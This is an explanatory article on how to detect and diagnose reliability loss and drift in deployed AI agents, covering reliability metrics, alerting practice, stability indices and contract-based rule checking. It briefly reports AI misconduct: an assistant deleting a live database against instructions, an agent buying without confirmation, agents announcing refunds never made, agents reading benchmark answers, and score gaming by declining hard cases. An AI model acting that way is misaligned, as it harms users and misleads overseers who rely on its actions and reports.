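# Reliability of deployed AI agents: measuring that behaviour has changed and finding out why

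## Deployed agents, symptoms and causes

An AI agent is a language model, together with the software around it, that carries out a task over several steps by calling tools. A tool is anything the software lets the model operate, such as a database search, a payment system or an email account. Companies deploy agents, or put them to work for real users, to write code, look things up and answer customers. The companies then have to notice when an agent gets worse and find out why. Noticing is often easier, because complaints pile up or the share of finished tasks falls. The cause may be in the model, the software, the data or the customers, and several of these can change in the same month.

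### One refund

An online shop might use an agent to handle refund requests. A customer writes that a $40 lamp arrived broken and asks for the money back. The shop's software puts a system prompt before this message, with standing instructions from the shop's engineers to check the customer's identity, follow the refund policy and pay out no more than $100. The model responds by requesting the identity check, and the software runs it and returns the result as text. The model then requests the refund policy, which covers broken goods, followed by a $40 payment and a confirmation email. Finally, it writes a message telling the customer that the money is on its way. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a testing guide from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, includes a sample test with the identity check, the capped payment and the confirmation.

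The software around the model is the harness (some papers write "scaffold"). It holds the prompts and tool definitions, controls how much of the conversation goes back to the model at each step, keeps any memory of earlier customers, and sets defaults such as how long the model reasons before it answers. Without a harness, the model could write a kind message about the lamp but could not move any money. Anthropic points out that a test of "an agent" always tests the model and the harness together. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents try to reproduce published research. It scored 95% after Anthropic fixed faults in the grading and the tasks and switched to a less restrictive harness, though Anthropic does not separate the effect of the new harness from that of the other fixes.

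An agent's trajectory is the sequence of steps and tool calls it takes on one task. For the lamp refund, it runs from the identity check through the policy lookup and the payment to the email. A trace is the stored record of a trajectory. Many authors use the two words interchangeably, but a run may be only partly stored, or not stored at all. The outcome is the state of the world when the agent stops, in this case whether the shop's accounts contain a $40 refund to the right person. An agent can announce a refund that never happened. It can also skip the identity check and still pay the right customer by luck, so a bad trajectory can produce a correct outcome.

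### Reliability and drift

The usual measure of an agent is its success rate, the share of tasks it completes. Suppose two refund agents each complete 75% of requests. Agent A handles every order paid in dollars and fails on all foreign-currency orders, which make up a quarter of requests. Agent B fails one time in four on any request. The shop can work around agent A's failures by sending foreign-currency orders to its staff, but it has no similar rule for picking out the requests that agent B will fail on.

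*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) treats this sort of difference as a matter of reliability, which it divides into four properties borrowed from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures can kill people. Consistency means the agent behaves the same way when it gets the same task again. Robustness means it copes when a tool times out, a data field is renamed or a customer phrases the request differently. Predictability means the agent's stated confidence matches how often it is right, and safety concerns how much damage its failures do.

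Their measure of consistent outcomes can differ greatly from average success. The tester runs each task $t$ several times, records the share of successes $\hat{p}_t$, and averages $(2\hat{p}_t - 1)^2$ over all tasks. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Agent A therefore gets a perfect 1, while agent B gets $(2 \times 0.75 - 1)^2 = 0.25$. Anthropic uses a more intuitive measure, the probability that several attempts all succeed. For three attempts by agent B it is $0.75^3$, or about 42%. Neither number replaces the success rate, since an agent that always fails is perfectly consistent.

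Rabanser and colleagues applied their metrics to 15 models on two benchmarks and found that reliability had improved far less than accuracy over 24 months of new releases. They deliberately exclude safety from their overall score because an agent that behaves well 99 times and wipes a database on the hundredth would still have an excellent average.

In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) call a system reliable if it performs its intended function dependably over a stated period and under stated operating conditions, and if there is evidence that it does. When the shop changes a prompt, a model or a tool, results from tests of the earlier configuration may no longer hold, so Pan and colleagues recommend testing the affected parts again.

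Drift is change in a deployed agent's behaviour over time, whether or not anyone changed the agent on purpose. An agent can drift even while its model stays the same. In *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026) ran agents with ten different memory systems through simulated histories of 50 to 200 sessions, questioning them during the run about things they had learned earlier. Accuracy tended to fall over the sessions, even though the model's weights (the numbers set by training) were frozen. Some memories lost details each time the model rewrote its notes. Others kept everything, but the agent retrieved similar entries instead of the right one, or an outdated fact instead of its replacement. Because the histories were synthetic, Zhu and colleagues knew the correct answer to every question, but their results don't show how fast accuracy falls in real use.

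Some papers use "drift" in other senses. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) applies "baseline behavioural drift" to the variation between runs of an identical prompt. That variation is present from the first day, so it is noise rather than change, but anyone looking for change has to measure it first. In *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (2026), drift happens inside a single run. It begins at the step after which the agent's actions no longer match any acceptable way of doing the task, as when the refund agent starts on the lamp and ends up editing the customer's subscription. If such failures become more common from March to April, the agent has drifted in the sense defined above.

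### What is broken, and why

Software engineers distinguished symptoms from causes before language models arrived. Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems*, a chapter on how the company keeps its online services running, says a monitoring system should address two questions: what is broken, and why. The first answer is the symptom and the second is the cause. For example, a website returns error pages (the symptom) because its database servers refuse connections (the cause). For an agent, a symptom is an observable sign that it is performing worse, such as a lower success rate or more complaints. A cause is the change or condition that produced the symptom and whose removal would end it.

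Google adds that the cause may be only an intermediate one. Slow database reads are a cause to the engineers who look after the website and a symptom to those who look after the database. Agents have the same layers. In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, complained that it had become forgetful and repetitive. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the harness was discarding the model's earlier reasoning on every turn, so the model kept working without the reasons for its previous steps. This happened because of a bug in a change meant to clear old reasoning only once, when a user came back to a session after more than an hour, so that resuming would be cheaper. The bug reached users because human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test had missed it.

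How far an investigator should follow such a chain depends on what needs repair. Correcting the code ended the forgetfulness, and better reviews might prevent similar bugs. Google defines a root cause as a defect whose repair gives confidence that the event will not happen again in the same way. It says that one incident can have several root causes, each needing its own repair.

An investigator of a worse score has nine places to look:

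- Training can plant a habit, as when a reward signal for one optional personality taught OpenAI's models to mention goblins and the habit spread to answers outside that personality, a history told in OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026).
- The model weights can change when a vendor puts a new version behind a model alias, a fixed name that customers write into their software.
- The servers that run the model can spoil the output of good weights, and Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a misconfiguration that occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions.
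- The harness can change in a single setting, such as the default reasoning effort that Anthropic lowered from high to medium in Claude Code, after which users found the agent less intelligent.
- The system prompt can do harm with one added line, and a limit on message length cost Claude Code 3% on one of Anthropic's evaluations.
- Tools and their data can change underneath the agent, which may then retrieve a superseded procedure and present it as current, an example that Pan and colleagues give.
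- Memory built up in use can fill with similar entries until the agent answers with a value that belongs to someone else, as Zhu and colleagues observed.
- The mix of users can shift towards requests that the agent always handled badly, so that its success rate falls although it would treat any given request as before.
- The judge, often another language model that scores the agent's work, can change without notice, and Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, warns that a team may then roll back a healthy product.

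The shop in the example controls only some of these. It writes the system prompt, usually runs the harness, and can keep old versions of both. The model's vendor controls the training, weights and servers unless the shop runs its own model, and nobody controls which customers write in to ask for a refund.

Unlike the other causes, a changed judge alters the score without changing the agent. The effect can be large. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, gave the same research proposals to an older and a newer version of three open-weight models. With Mistral-Small 3.1 and 3.2, the newer version gave a single score to 93% of 300 proposals, and 59% of the proposals in the older version's top 30% dropped out of the newer version's. The newer version was also more lenient on average, so a team that tracked only the average would have seen an improvement. It could still tell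 good work from bad when judging code reviews, so a test on that task would have missed the problem.

*PromptOps* (2026) uses "judge drift" to mean that a judge agrees less with human graders than it used to. This can happen even to a frozen judge when users behave differently or new kinds of case arrive. For example, a judge that graded refunds for broken lamps well may grade refunds for cancelled concerts badly.

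### Specification, provenance and three views

A specification is a written statement of how the agent should behave. It can be as loose as a system prompt or as strict as a formal rule. A short program can check every trace against "Pay out no more than $100", but checking "Be helpful about damaged goods" takes a person or a judge. Pan and colleagues propose something in between, a standard operating procedure of the kind a company would give a junior employee. It lists the tools the agent may use, the actions it must not take, the conditions for stopping or asking for help, the checks it has to make and the actions that need a human's confirmation. They want permissions that the agent cannot waive to enforce the procedure, because they do not trust the document by itself. Anthropic notes that two engineers can read the same specification and come away with different ideas of what the agent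 should do in unusual cases. They might disagree, for example, about whether a lamp counts as damaged goods if the customer broke it while screwing in the bulb.

W3C, the web standards body, defines provenance in *PROV-Overview* (2013) as information about the entities, activities and people involved in producing something, which others can use to assess its quality or trustworthiness. The provenance of the $40 refund would include the model version, the harness release, the text of the system prompt on that day, and the policy document with its edit history. OpenAI's *Trace grading*, a manual page for developers, recommends traces over black-box evaluation for understanding why an agent succeeds or fails, but a trace covers only part of the provenance. A trace of the lamp request would contain the policy as the model received it but would not show that a colleague had rewritten it the evening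 before.

Engineers and researchers differ over which of these records a company should rely on. Some would monitor behaviour and outcomes, and Google's advice to spend much more effort on catching symptoms than causes supports them. Others would write a specification and check behaviour against it. Still others would record provenance, so that an investigator can trace a bad result to whatever produced it. They disagree about whether a company needs to know the cause before it can act, whether anyone can specify good behaviour completely enough to check it, how often a provenance record leads to the cause, and who can obtain such a record and what it costs.

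## The case for monitoring behaviour and outcomes

The idea that a company should watch behaviour and outcomes first, and look for causes afterwards, comes from people who kept large websites running. In *My Philosophy on Alerting*, Rob Ewaschuk draws on seven years of being on call at Google. He argues that a page, an alert that can wake an engineer at any hour, should mean that users are suffering or soon will be, not just that a component looks unhealthy. Google's chapter on symptoms and causes grew out of his essay.

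Ewaschuk gives the example of a database server. Users care whether their queries fail, not whether the server is running, and most of them don't know it exists. His list of what users care about is short: the service should work and return correct results, it should be fast, their data should be safe and up to date, and the features they rely on should be there. A few rules can cover all of this, and they will catch a failure whatever its cause, including one nobody had thought of. Rules about causes catch only the causes that somebody listed in advance.

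Nobody could list in advance everything that might change an AI agent's behaviour. An engineer at OpenAI, for example, probably wouldn't have thought to write an alarm for a reward signal that makes a model mention goblins. An alarm on complaints about odd answers doesn't require anyone to predict the cause.

A team that has an alarm on the database still needs one on failed queries, because queries can fail for other reasons. It then has two alarms for the same event and must tune both. The database alarm may also go off without any harm following, perhaps because a colleague is replacing the server on purpose, or because newer software switches to another server when one fails.

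### The cost of false alarms

Suppose the refund shop ignores this advice and sets 40 alarms, one for every component it can name, such as the response time of the payment service, the size of the agent's memory and the length of its answers. Each alarm goes off on 1% of days when nothing is wrong. If the alarms are independent, the chance that none goes off on such a day is $0.99^{40} \approx 0.67$. The shop would therefore get at least one false alarm on about 33% of days, or about 120 days a year. A single alarm on failed refunds, with the same 1% error, would give a false alarm on three or four days a year.

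Adding alarms also lowers the share that are worth answering. If something really breaks on 2% of days and the alarms always catch it, 40 alarms will produce false ones on roughly another 32% of days, so only about one alarm day in 17 is genuine. With the single alarm, two in three are. Ewaschuk considers an alert broken if it is right less than half the time, and thinks even one with 10% false positives deserves another look. By those standards the single alarm isn't broken, but it does deserve another look because a third of its alerts are false.

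In practice, alarms are seldom independent, because one network fault can set off ten of them. The false alarms would therefore fall on fewer days, but they would still average 0.4 a day.

Google says that people who are paged frequently second-guess the alerts, skim them and eventually ignore a real one. This happened to the team behind Bigtable, Google's internal storage system. Its alerts were based on the average performance that a test client experienced, which the slowest 5% of requests dragged down. Engineers spent so much time sorting alerts that they often missed the problems that did affect users. They temporarily loosened the target, switched off the email alerts and used the time to repair the storage system. The alerts had already measured something close to a symptom, so following Ewaschuk's rule does not by itself prevent excessive alerts, and the threshold also matters.

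### The causes Ewaschuk would still watch

Ewaschuk still wants teams to use what they know about causes, because users see no warning of some failures. A nearly full disk works normally until it is full, so he would page someone if, for example, usage has passed 80% and the remaining space will run out within four hours.

He also makes an exception for a known cause whose effect is too small to stand out from normal failures. A service that is available 99.99% of the time fails 10 requests in 100,000. If a common event adds one more failure per 100,000, the change won't be noticeable in the failure rate, so the only practical alarm is one on the event itself. He makes another exception when the outermost server, where measurements match what users experience, can't distinguish a slow credit-card check, which is tolerable, from a slow product page, which isn't. In that case he would move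 the alarm inwards to the first point where the two can be told apart.

For everything else, he suggests a compromise in which the symptom triggers the alert and the page includes a short list of the cause-based rules firing at that moment. An engineer woken by a burst of server errors might see that a cleanup job is behind, a search index is stale and part of the user database is down, and would start with the database. A shop could do the same for its agent. A page about failed refunds could mention that the payment service moved to a new version that afternoon.

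The exception for faults below the noise matters more for agents than for websites. If an agent handles 100 refund requests a day and completes 80% of them, chance alone typically moves its daily success rate by about four percentage points in either direction. A new fault that causes two more requests in a hundred to fail will not stand out from that variation, even though two failed refunds a day would soon annoy customers.

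Agents also fail less visibly than websites. Google notes that counting error codes catches requests that fail outright, but only a test of the whole system can detect that it is serving the wrong content. If an agent says it issued a refund when it didn't, it produces no error code. Applying Ewaschuk's advice to agents therefore requires measuring what they did and how consistently they did it, usually on tasks with known answers.

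### Twelve measures of an agent

Rabanser and colleagues offer the most developed set of reliability metrics, twelve in all, covering consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. Each metric runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

Four of the twelve belong to consistency. The first, outcome consistency ($C_{\text{out}}$), is the average on which refund agent A scored 1 and agent B 0.25. Its formula comes from the variance of a pass-or-fail result, $\hat p_t(1-\hat p_t)$, which can never exceed 0.25. Dividing by that maximum and subtracting from 1 gives the score for a task:

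$$1 - \frac{\hat p_t(1-\hat p_t)}{0.25} = (2\hat p_t - 1)^2$$

Suppose two agents each attempt ten tasks five times. The first solves eight of the tasks on every run and never solves the other two. The second solves each task on four of its five runs. Both have a success rate of 80%, but the first has an outcome consistency of 1 and the second has $(2 \times 0.8 - 1)^2 = 0.36$.

An earlier version of the paper would have given the second agent a score of 0. It used the formula for estimating a population's variance from a sample, which for five runs gives $\tfrac{5}{4} \times 0.16 = 0.20$, and divided this by 0.16. The result was above 1, so the score came out negative and the software rounded it up to 0. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the online companion to the paper, this happened to every task on which the runs disagreed. Four readers independently noticed the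 error, and the formula above is the corrected one.

The score depends partly on how many times each task is run. An agent with a true 80% chance of success on every task will not succeed in exactly four runs out of five each time. Sometimes it will succeed in five or three, and over many tasks its score will average 0.49 with five runs per task but 0.37 with fifty. If a team changed the number of runs between March and April, the score would change even if the agent had not.

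Trajectory consistency concerns the route the agent took, and it has two parts:

$$C^{d}_{\text{traj}} = 1 - \text{average JSD}, \qquad C^{s}_{\text{traj}} = 1 - \text{average}\;\frac{d_{\text{lev}}(a_i, a_j)}{\max(|a_i|, |a_j|)}$$

The averages cover all pairs of runs on the same task. JSD, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, measures how differently two runs divide their steps among the available actions, and is 0 when the proportions are identical. In the other formula, $a_i$ and $a_j$ are the two sequences of actions, $|a_i|$ is the length of $a_i$, and $d_{\text{lev}}$ counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into the other. Princeton's *Methodology* limits the comparison to successful runs, on the grounds that failures may vary for unrelated reasons.

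The lamp refund shows why both parts are needed. If a run looks up the policy before checking the identity, the proportions are the same as in a normal run, so $C^{d}_{\text{traj}}$ is 1. The swap takes two edits in a sequence of four, so $C^{s}_{\text{traj}}$ is 0.5. If a run skips the identity check altogether, that is only one edit, and $C^{s}_{\text{traj}}$ is 0.75. Judged by order alone, the harmless swap looks worse than the missing check, which could send the refund to a stranger. The missing check does lower $C^{d}_{\text{traj}}$ below 1.

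The last consistency metric covers resources such as cost, time and calls to the model. It divides the standard deviation of each by its mean, averages these ratios and applies $e^{-x}$ to the average, so that perfectly steady resource use scores 1.

All three robustness metrics have the same form:

$$R = \min\left(\frac{\text{accuracy under disturbance}}{\text{accuracy without it}},\; 1\right)$$

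An agent whose success rate drops from 80% to 72% when customers phrase their requests differently has a prompt robustness of 0.9. The other two disturbances are tool faults and changes to the environment that don't alter meaning, such as a departure time written as 2:00 PM instead of 14:00. Scores are capped at 1, so an agent gets no credit for doing better under disturbance.

Predictability depends on a question put to the agent after each task: how confident is it, from 0 to 100, that it got this right? Calibration compares the answers with the results. The tester sorts tasks into $B$ groups by stated confidence (ten, in Princeton's case) and computes

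$$P_{\text{cal}} = 1 - \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\bar y_b - \bar c_b\right|$$

where $N$ is the number of tasks, $n_b$ is the number in group $b$, $\bar y_b$ is the share of those that succeeded and $\bar c_b$ is the average stated confidence. If the agent says "90%" and is right 55% of the time, that group contributes an error of 0.35, weighted by its size.

An agent that succeeds on 80% of tasks and reports 80% confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores don't help the shop choose which refunds to send to staff. Discrimination measures how well confidence separates successes from failures. It is the share of success-and-failure pairs in which the agent was more confident about the success, and an agent whose confidence is unrelated to its success scores about 0.5. The third metric, the Brier score, is 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence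 and result, and it reflects both calibration and discrimination. The agent that always reports 80% confidence scores 0.84 on it.

Rabanser and colleagues measure safety by compliance, the share of tasks in which the agent broke none of a fixed set of rules, and by harm severity, which concerns how bad the violations were. The language model GPT-4o judges both from the traces, and the researchers acknowledge that it has reliability problems as a judge. Their overall score averages consistency, robustness and the Brier score.

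### What 15 models did

The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and were released between March 2024 and May 2026. Rabanser and colleagues tested them on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require browsing the web, reading files and reasoning over several steps. τ-bench simulates airline customers who want to change bookings or get refunds, and an agent passes only if the airline's database ends up in the right state. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26.

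Each model attempted each task five times, with the temperature (which controls randomness in word choice) set to zero where the vendor allowed it. GPT-4o generated five paraphrases of each task, with typos, abbreviations and half-finished sentences. Software also injected faults into 20% of tool calls.

The fault test was milder than that last figure suggests. In the published pseudocode, the software that injects the faults retries a faulty call up to three times before the agent sees any failure, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery. As a result, $0.2 \times 0.7 \times 0.5 \times 0.3 = 2.1\%$ of calls end in an error that reaches the agent. Nearly all the models scored close to 1 on fault robustness, but with a test this mild, that isn't strong evidence that they would cope with a serious outage at the payment company. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their disturbances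 cover only part of what agents meet in practice.

Paraphrasing requests did more damage than breaking tools, and some models that coped with broken tools lost accuracy when the same request was reworded. This was especially true on GAIA, where a slightly different reading can lead the agent to a completely different search. Across repeated runs, the models tended to choose the same kinds of action but in a different order. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so, possibly because larger models have more ways to do the same task. Calibration improved clearly in newer models. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but hardly at all on GAIA, where the models' confidence now reflects their overall failure rate more accurately but is hardly better at predicting which tasks they will fail. Newer models also broke fewer rules, and the most common violation was an incorrect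 charge or refund.

Three comparisons between an older and a newer model's scores on the tracker give an idea of how far reliability lags behind accuracy. The Google figures come from Princeton's *Provider*, the tracker's listing by vendor, and the OpenAI figures come from Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

| Older and newer model | Benchmark | Accuracy | Overall reliability | Cut in failures | Cut in the distance to perfect reliability |
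|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro | GAIA | 52.5% to 76.2% | 0.78 to 0.82 | about 50% | about 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro | τ-bench | 71.8% to 82.1% | 0.81 to 0.86 | about 37% | about 25% |
| GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 | τ-bench | 60.3% to 79.5% | 0.81 to 0.89 | about 48% | about 40% |

A score that starts at 0.81 has little room to rise, so the last two columns show how much of the remaining distance the newer model covered. By that measure, reliability lags badly on GAIA and only slightly for GPT-5.5 on τ-bench. Rabanser and colleagues also found moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. They suggest that τ-bench's narrow set of possible actions makes steady behaviour easier, though they don't rule out other explanations.

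The paper's overall score also depends on accuracy more than it is meant to. GPT-5.5 got a Brier score of 0.844 on τ-bench. An agent with the same success rate that simply reported that average, 79.5%, as its confidence on every task would have got 0.837. Most of GPT-5.5's predictability score therefore comes from succeeding more often. GPT-5.2 got 0.695, less than the roughly 0.76 it would have got by always reporting its average.

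An agent that fails most of its tasks can still behave consistently. Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports an accuracy of 20.5% for that model, an outcome consistency of 0.761 and a robustness of 0.979. The model failed most tasks repeatedly, and paraphrasing hardly made its results worse. GPT-5.2 was three times as accurate, but its outcome consistency was only slightly higher, at 0.795.

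Rabanser and colleagues expect readers to object that reliability will follow as models become more capable, since an agent that is always right is also perfectly consistent. They answer that this holds only at perfect accuracy, and that below it two equally accurate agents can fail in quite different ways. Writing for general readers in *New Paper*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan say that unpredictable failures stop mattering at 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy for agents that act alone where the stakes are high. They doubt that agents based on language models are on course to reach that level. They expect each tenfold cut in unreliability to be as hard as the one before, so they don't trust a straight-line extrapolation of their data, which would make agents perfectly reliable in three years.

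As of late November 2026, the tracker still covered the same 15 agents, the newest being GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. It includes nothing released after May 2026, so the lag has been shown only for models up to that month. Princeton reports that GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors.

The team also had to repair its own tests. On GAIA, the agents could reach the answers in a file, could tell from a file path which benchmark they were taking, and sometimes found a public copy of the answers on the web. On τ-bench, faulty answer keys made agents look overconfident, because an agent that solved a task and said so lost marks when the key was wrong. Predictability rose for nearly every model after the team removed the bad tasks. A company that builds its own test set should expect some apparent problems with its agents to come from the test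 set.

Rabanser and colleagues base their strongest claim for such measures on three public failures. An AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database against instructions, OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase without asking the user to confirm it, and a New York City chatbot gave businesses illegal advice. For each failure, they name metrics that could have given early warning, such as harm severity for the deletion and compliance for the purchase. This is plausible, but they reasoned after the event and did not test those agents. A severity test would have warned Replit only if it had given the agent a database to delete.

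### The Agent Stability Index

Running a fixed set of tasks shows how an agent behaves in the test. *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) instead proposes the Agent Stability Index (ASI), which is computed from agents' ordinary work. The index is meant for systems in which several agents pass tasks to one another, and it compares their present behaviour with their first 20 interactions. It has 12 components in four groups.

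| Group | Weight | Components |
|---|---|---|
| Response consistency | 0.30 | similarity of answers to equivalent requests; stability of the reasoning steps; match between confidence and accuracy |
| Tool use | 0.25 | which tools the agents call; in what order; with what parameter values |
| Coordination between agents | 0.25 | how often agents agree; how many messages a handover takes; whether each agent keeps to its own kind of task |
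| Behavioural boundaries | 0.20 | length of output; new kinds of error; how often a human has to step in |

Each component runs from 0 to 1, with 1 meaning perfect stability. The index averages the three components in each group and then takes the weighted sum:

$$\text{ASI} = 0.30\,\bar C + 0.25\,\bar T + 0.25\,\bar I + 0.20\,\bar B$$

Here $\bar C$, $\bar T$, $\bar I$ and $\bar B$ are the group averages, in the order the table lists them. The software computes the index over a rolling window of 50 interactions and raises the alarm when it stays below 0.75 for three windows in a row.

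Combining the components reduces false alarms. Twelve separate alarms, each wrong on 1% of days, would give a false alarm on about 11% of days, and requiring three low windows in a row also filters out brief dips. But averaging can hide a serious failure. If the three tool-use components fell to zero while every other component stayed perfect, the index would be exactly 0.75 and no alarm would go off. Rath calls the rate of human intervention "the ultimate drift indicator", yet it is one of three components in a group with weight 0.20, so it can never move the index by as much as 0.07. It is the component closest to what Ewaschuk means by a symptom, and its score could fall to zero without setting off an alarm. Rath does not derive the weights from data.

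Rath's results come from simulations of 847 workflows in business automation, financial analysis and compliance. The simulations used behavioural characteristics of GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Rath set the correct answers through the simulation parameters. The index first fell below 0.85 after a median of 73 interactions, and systems that drifted completed 50.6% of their tasks, compared with 87.3% for stable systems. These figures follow from Rath's assumptions about how agents drift, so they can't show how many deployed agents drift or how quickly, although Rath sometimes treats them as observations in the paper's closing discussion.

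The same simulations include a remedy that relies on monitoring scores and doesn't require anyone to know which old message or memory caused the problem. The software sends work to agents with steady scores and resets any agent whose score falls, clearing its accumulated context and restarting it from the original prompts. After 200 interactions, the index stood at 0.84 with this remedy and 0.67 without it. Whether the remedy works as well on real agents is an open question, but restarting a misbehaving program before finding the cause is a long-accepted practice in software.

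More fundamentally, most of the 12 components register change whether or not it does any harm. If the shop switches to a better model that finishes refunds in fewer steps, its tool sequences and answer lengths will move away from the baseline and the index will fall. Google's rule is that, except in narrow security audits, engineers should never trigger an alert just because "something seems a bit weird". Ewaschuk puts signals of this sort in sub-critical alerts, which are tickets or daily reports that a named person has to look at. The index would be better suited to these than to paging engineers.

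### A better score with the fault still in place

A team accountable for a score may raise it without fixing the underlying fault. Suppose the shop's agent always completes eight of ten kinds of refund and completes the other two half the time. Its success rate is 90% and its outcome consistency is 0.8. To raise consistency, an engineer adds a line to the system prompt telling the agent to decline those two kinds. Consistency rises to 1, the success rate falls to 80%, and whatever made the two kinds difficult is still there. The overall reliability score does not include accuracy, so the team could report the change as progress.

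Retries can cause the same problem more innocently. If the payment service fails one call in five and the harness retries until the call succeeds, fault robustness looks excellent while the service keeps failing. Google lists failures masked by retries among the problems a team can find only by looking inside the system.

Rabanser and colleagues themselves write that metrics "can be gamed", and that a team which optimises the scores without addressing the underlying failures could create a false sense of security. They also accept that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing the wrong goal, and that a company might use good scores to justify releasing an agent too early. They argue that a good score should be necessary for deployment but never sufficient, that human oversight, tests in a closed environment and incident monitoring must continue, and that developers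 should report reliability alongside accuracy.

The answer is reasonable but covers only part of the problem. Reporting accuracy would reveal the change made by the engineer who taught the agent to decline, because one number went up while the other went down. It would not reveal the retries, because customers still get their money and every score stays high until the payment service fails for longer than the harness waits.

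## The case for checking behaviour against a written specification

Suppose the refund agent paid out on 80% of requests in March and 70% in April. A monitor would flag the change, but whether the agent got worse depends on what the shop wanted. If the refund policy asks for a photo of the damage and the agent has started insisting on one, it may have improved. People who favour written specifications argue that "worse" has no meaning until someone writes down what the agent should do. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (Song, 2026), which describes a method for companies that run agents, applies this argument to maintenance. Vendors retire models, colleagues revise policies and data sources change format, and without a specification separate from the prompt, engineers have nothing to test the changed agent against.

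That argument is overstated. A customer who never got the $40 that the agent announced doesn't need a specification to know that something is wrong. But a success rate depends on one, because somebody has to decide what counts as success, and that decision can be wrong, as it was in τ-bench's faulty answer keys.

A specification also helps with diagnosis, because an investigator can ask what happened to the relevant clause. Suppose the agent refunds $140 for a pair of broken chairs and the shop's accountant objects. The refund could have happened in five ways.

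| Finding | How the $140 refund came about | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Missing clause | No rule limits refunds | Add a limit |
| Ambiguous clause | "No more than $100" could apply to each item or to the whole order, and the chairs cost $70 each | Reword the rule |
| Contradictory clauses | One rule caps refunds at $100 and another promises a full refund for broken goods | Decide which rule wins |
| Ignored clause | The model received a clear cap and paid $140 anyway | Enforce the cap outside the model |
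| Clause never loaded | The live system still uses an old prompt without the cap | Correct the deployment |

A better model would probably help only with the ignored clause.

### From rules to tests and back

Song's method starts with a contract, a short document listing what the agent must do, what it must not do, and when it must withhold a decision or pass it to a person. Every rule has a permanent number, and the person accountable for refunds approves the wording. Test scripts and tool settings are in separate files that refer to the rule numbers, so an engineer can rename a tool without changing the rules. The contract also covers missing evidence. If the order database times out, the agent must not treat the failed lookup as evidence that the customer never bought a lamp.

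Next, people who know the business describe situations that test each rule, including ordinary requests, borderline cases, breakdowns and attacks. In one of Song's examples, an agent approves product reviews, but the service that holds the moderation policy is down. A simulated customer presses the agent for its best guess. The agent passes only if it leaves the review unpublished, says it can't retrieve the policy and sends the review to a person.

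Engineers turn each situation into many test cases and run each case several times. A case passes only if every run passes. Under Song's template, all cases must pass for safety rules and 95% must pass for quality rules, and a new version goes live only if it meets the threshold in each situation separately. In Song's example, engineers using a combined score would approve a release that raises accuracy from 86% to 91% but does 4% worse on a rule such as the one against leaking personal data.

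Repeated tests still miss rare faults. If the agent breaks the refund cap in one run out of 100, five runs of a test will all pass 95% of the time. An engineer would need about 300 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once. Song therefore has good reason to want software outside the model to approve or refuse each action while the agent works.

After release, software matches every run to one of the described situations and grades it, and each failure goes to whoever can repair it. If a rule and a test situation both covered the case, engineers look for a fault in the agent or its sources of information. If a rule covered the case but no situation did, testers add one. If the rule was unclear or absent, the contract's owner rewrites it. The failed case then joins the test set, and nobody may drop it just to make a new version pass.

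The method also makes some kinds of score manipulation harder. Song classifies a run as "avoidable abstention" when the agent declines or escalates a request that it had the evidence and authority to settle. If an engineer taught the refund agent to decline difficult requests, that count would rise. Song also forbids an automatic prompt optimiser from changing the criteria that determine its score. But the paper illustrates the method with a small test suite and an invented case, and Song acknowledges that neither is a controlled experiment.

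### Refund rules that software can check

One way to enforce such rules is ContrAgent, a program that sits between an agent and its tools. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, give each contract two parts. The assumption covers what the agent's surroundings must supply, such as valid authorisation data from the policy service. The guarantee covers what the agent must do as long as the assumption holds. Both use temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events. The rule that a refund may happen only after a policy check becomes

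$$(\neg\,\text{refund}\;\;U\;\;\text{check})\;\vee\;G\,\neg\,\text{refund}$$

where $\neg$ means "not", $U$ "until", $\vee$ "or" and $G$ "always". In words, either there is no refund until a check has taken place, or there is never a refund. "Refund" and "check" stand for tests that need no language model, in this case whether the agent called a particular tool. Other tests compare an amount with a limit or count earlier calls. A contract can therefore forbid a third transfer even though each transfer would be harmless on its own.

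A language model drafts the formulas from the policy document, and software translates them back into English for a person to review. ContrAgent builds a small checker from each formula and updates it after every event. In one example, the agent may refund up to $42 once it has approval. When it gets approval and proposes $50, ContrAgent stops the call before any money moves. The agent receives a short explanation, so it can try again with a smaller amount. Engineers can run the same checkers over stored traces.

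ContrAgent's reports name the contract, the action, and whether the assumption or the guarantee failed, so readers can tell a broken policy service from an agent that broke a rule. The software also searches the rules for contradictions, such as one rule that allows at most five calls to a tool and another that requires more than seven. It can miss rules that conflict only after certain actions. For example, a rule that every refund needs a confirmation email conflicts with a ban on emails, but the search can miss this because an agent that never issues refunds satisfies both.

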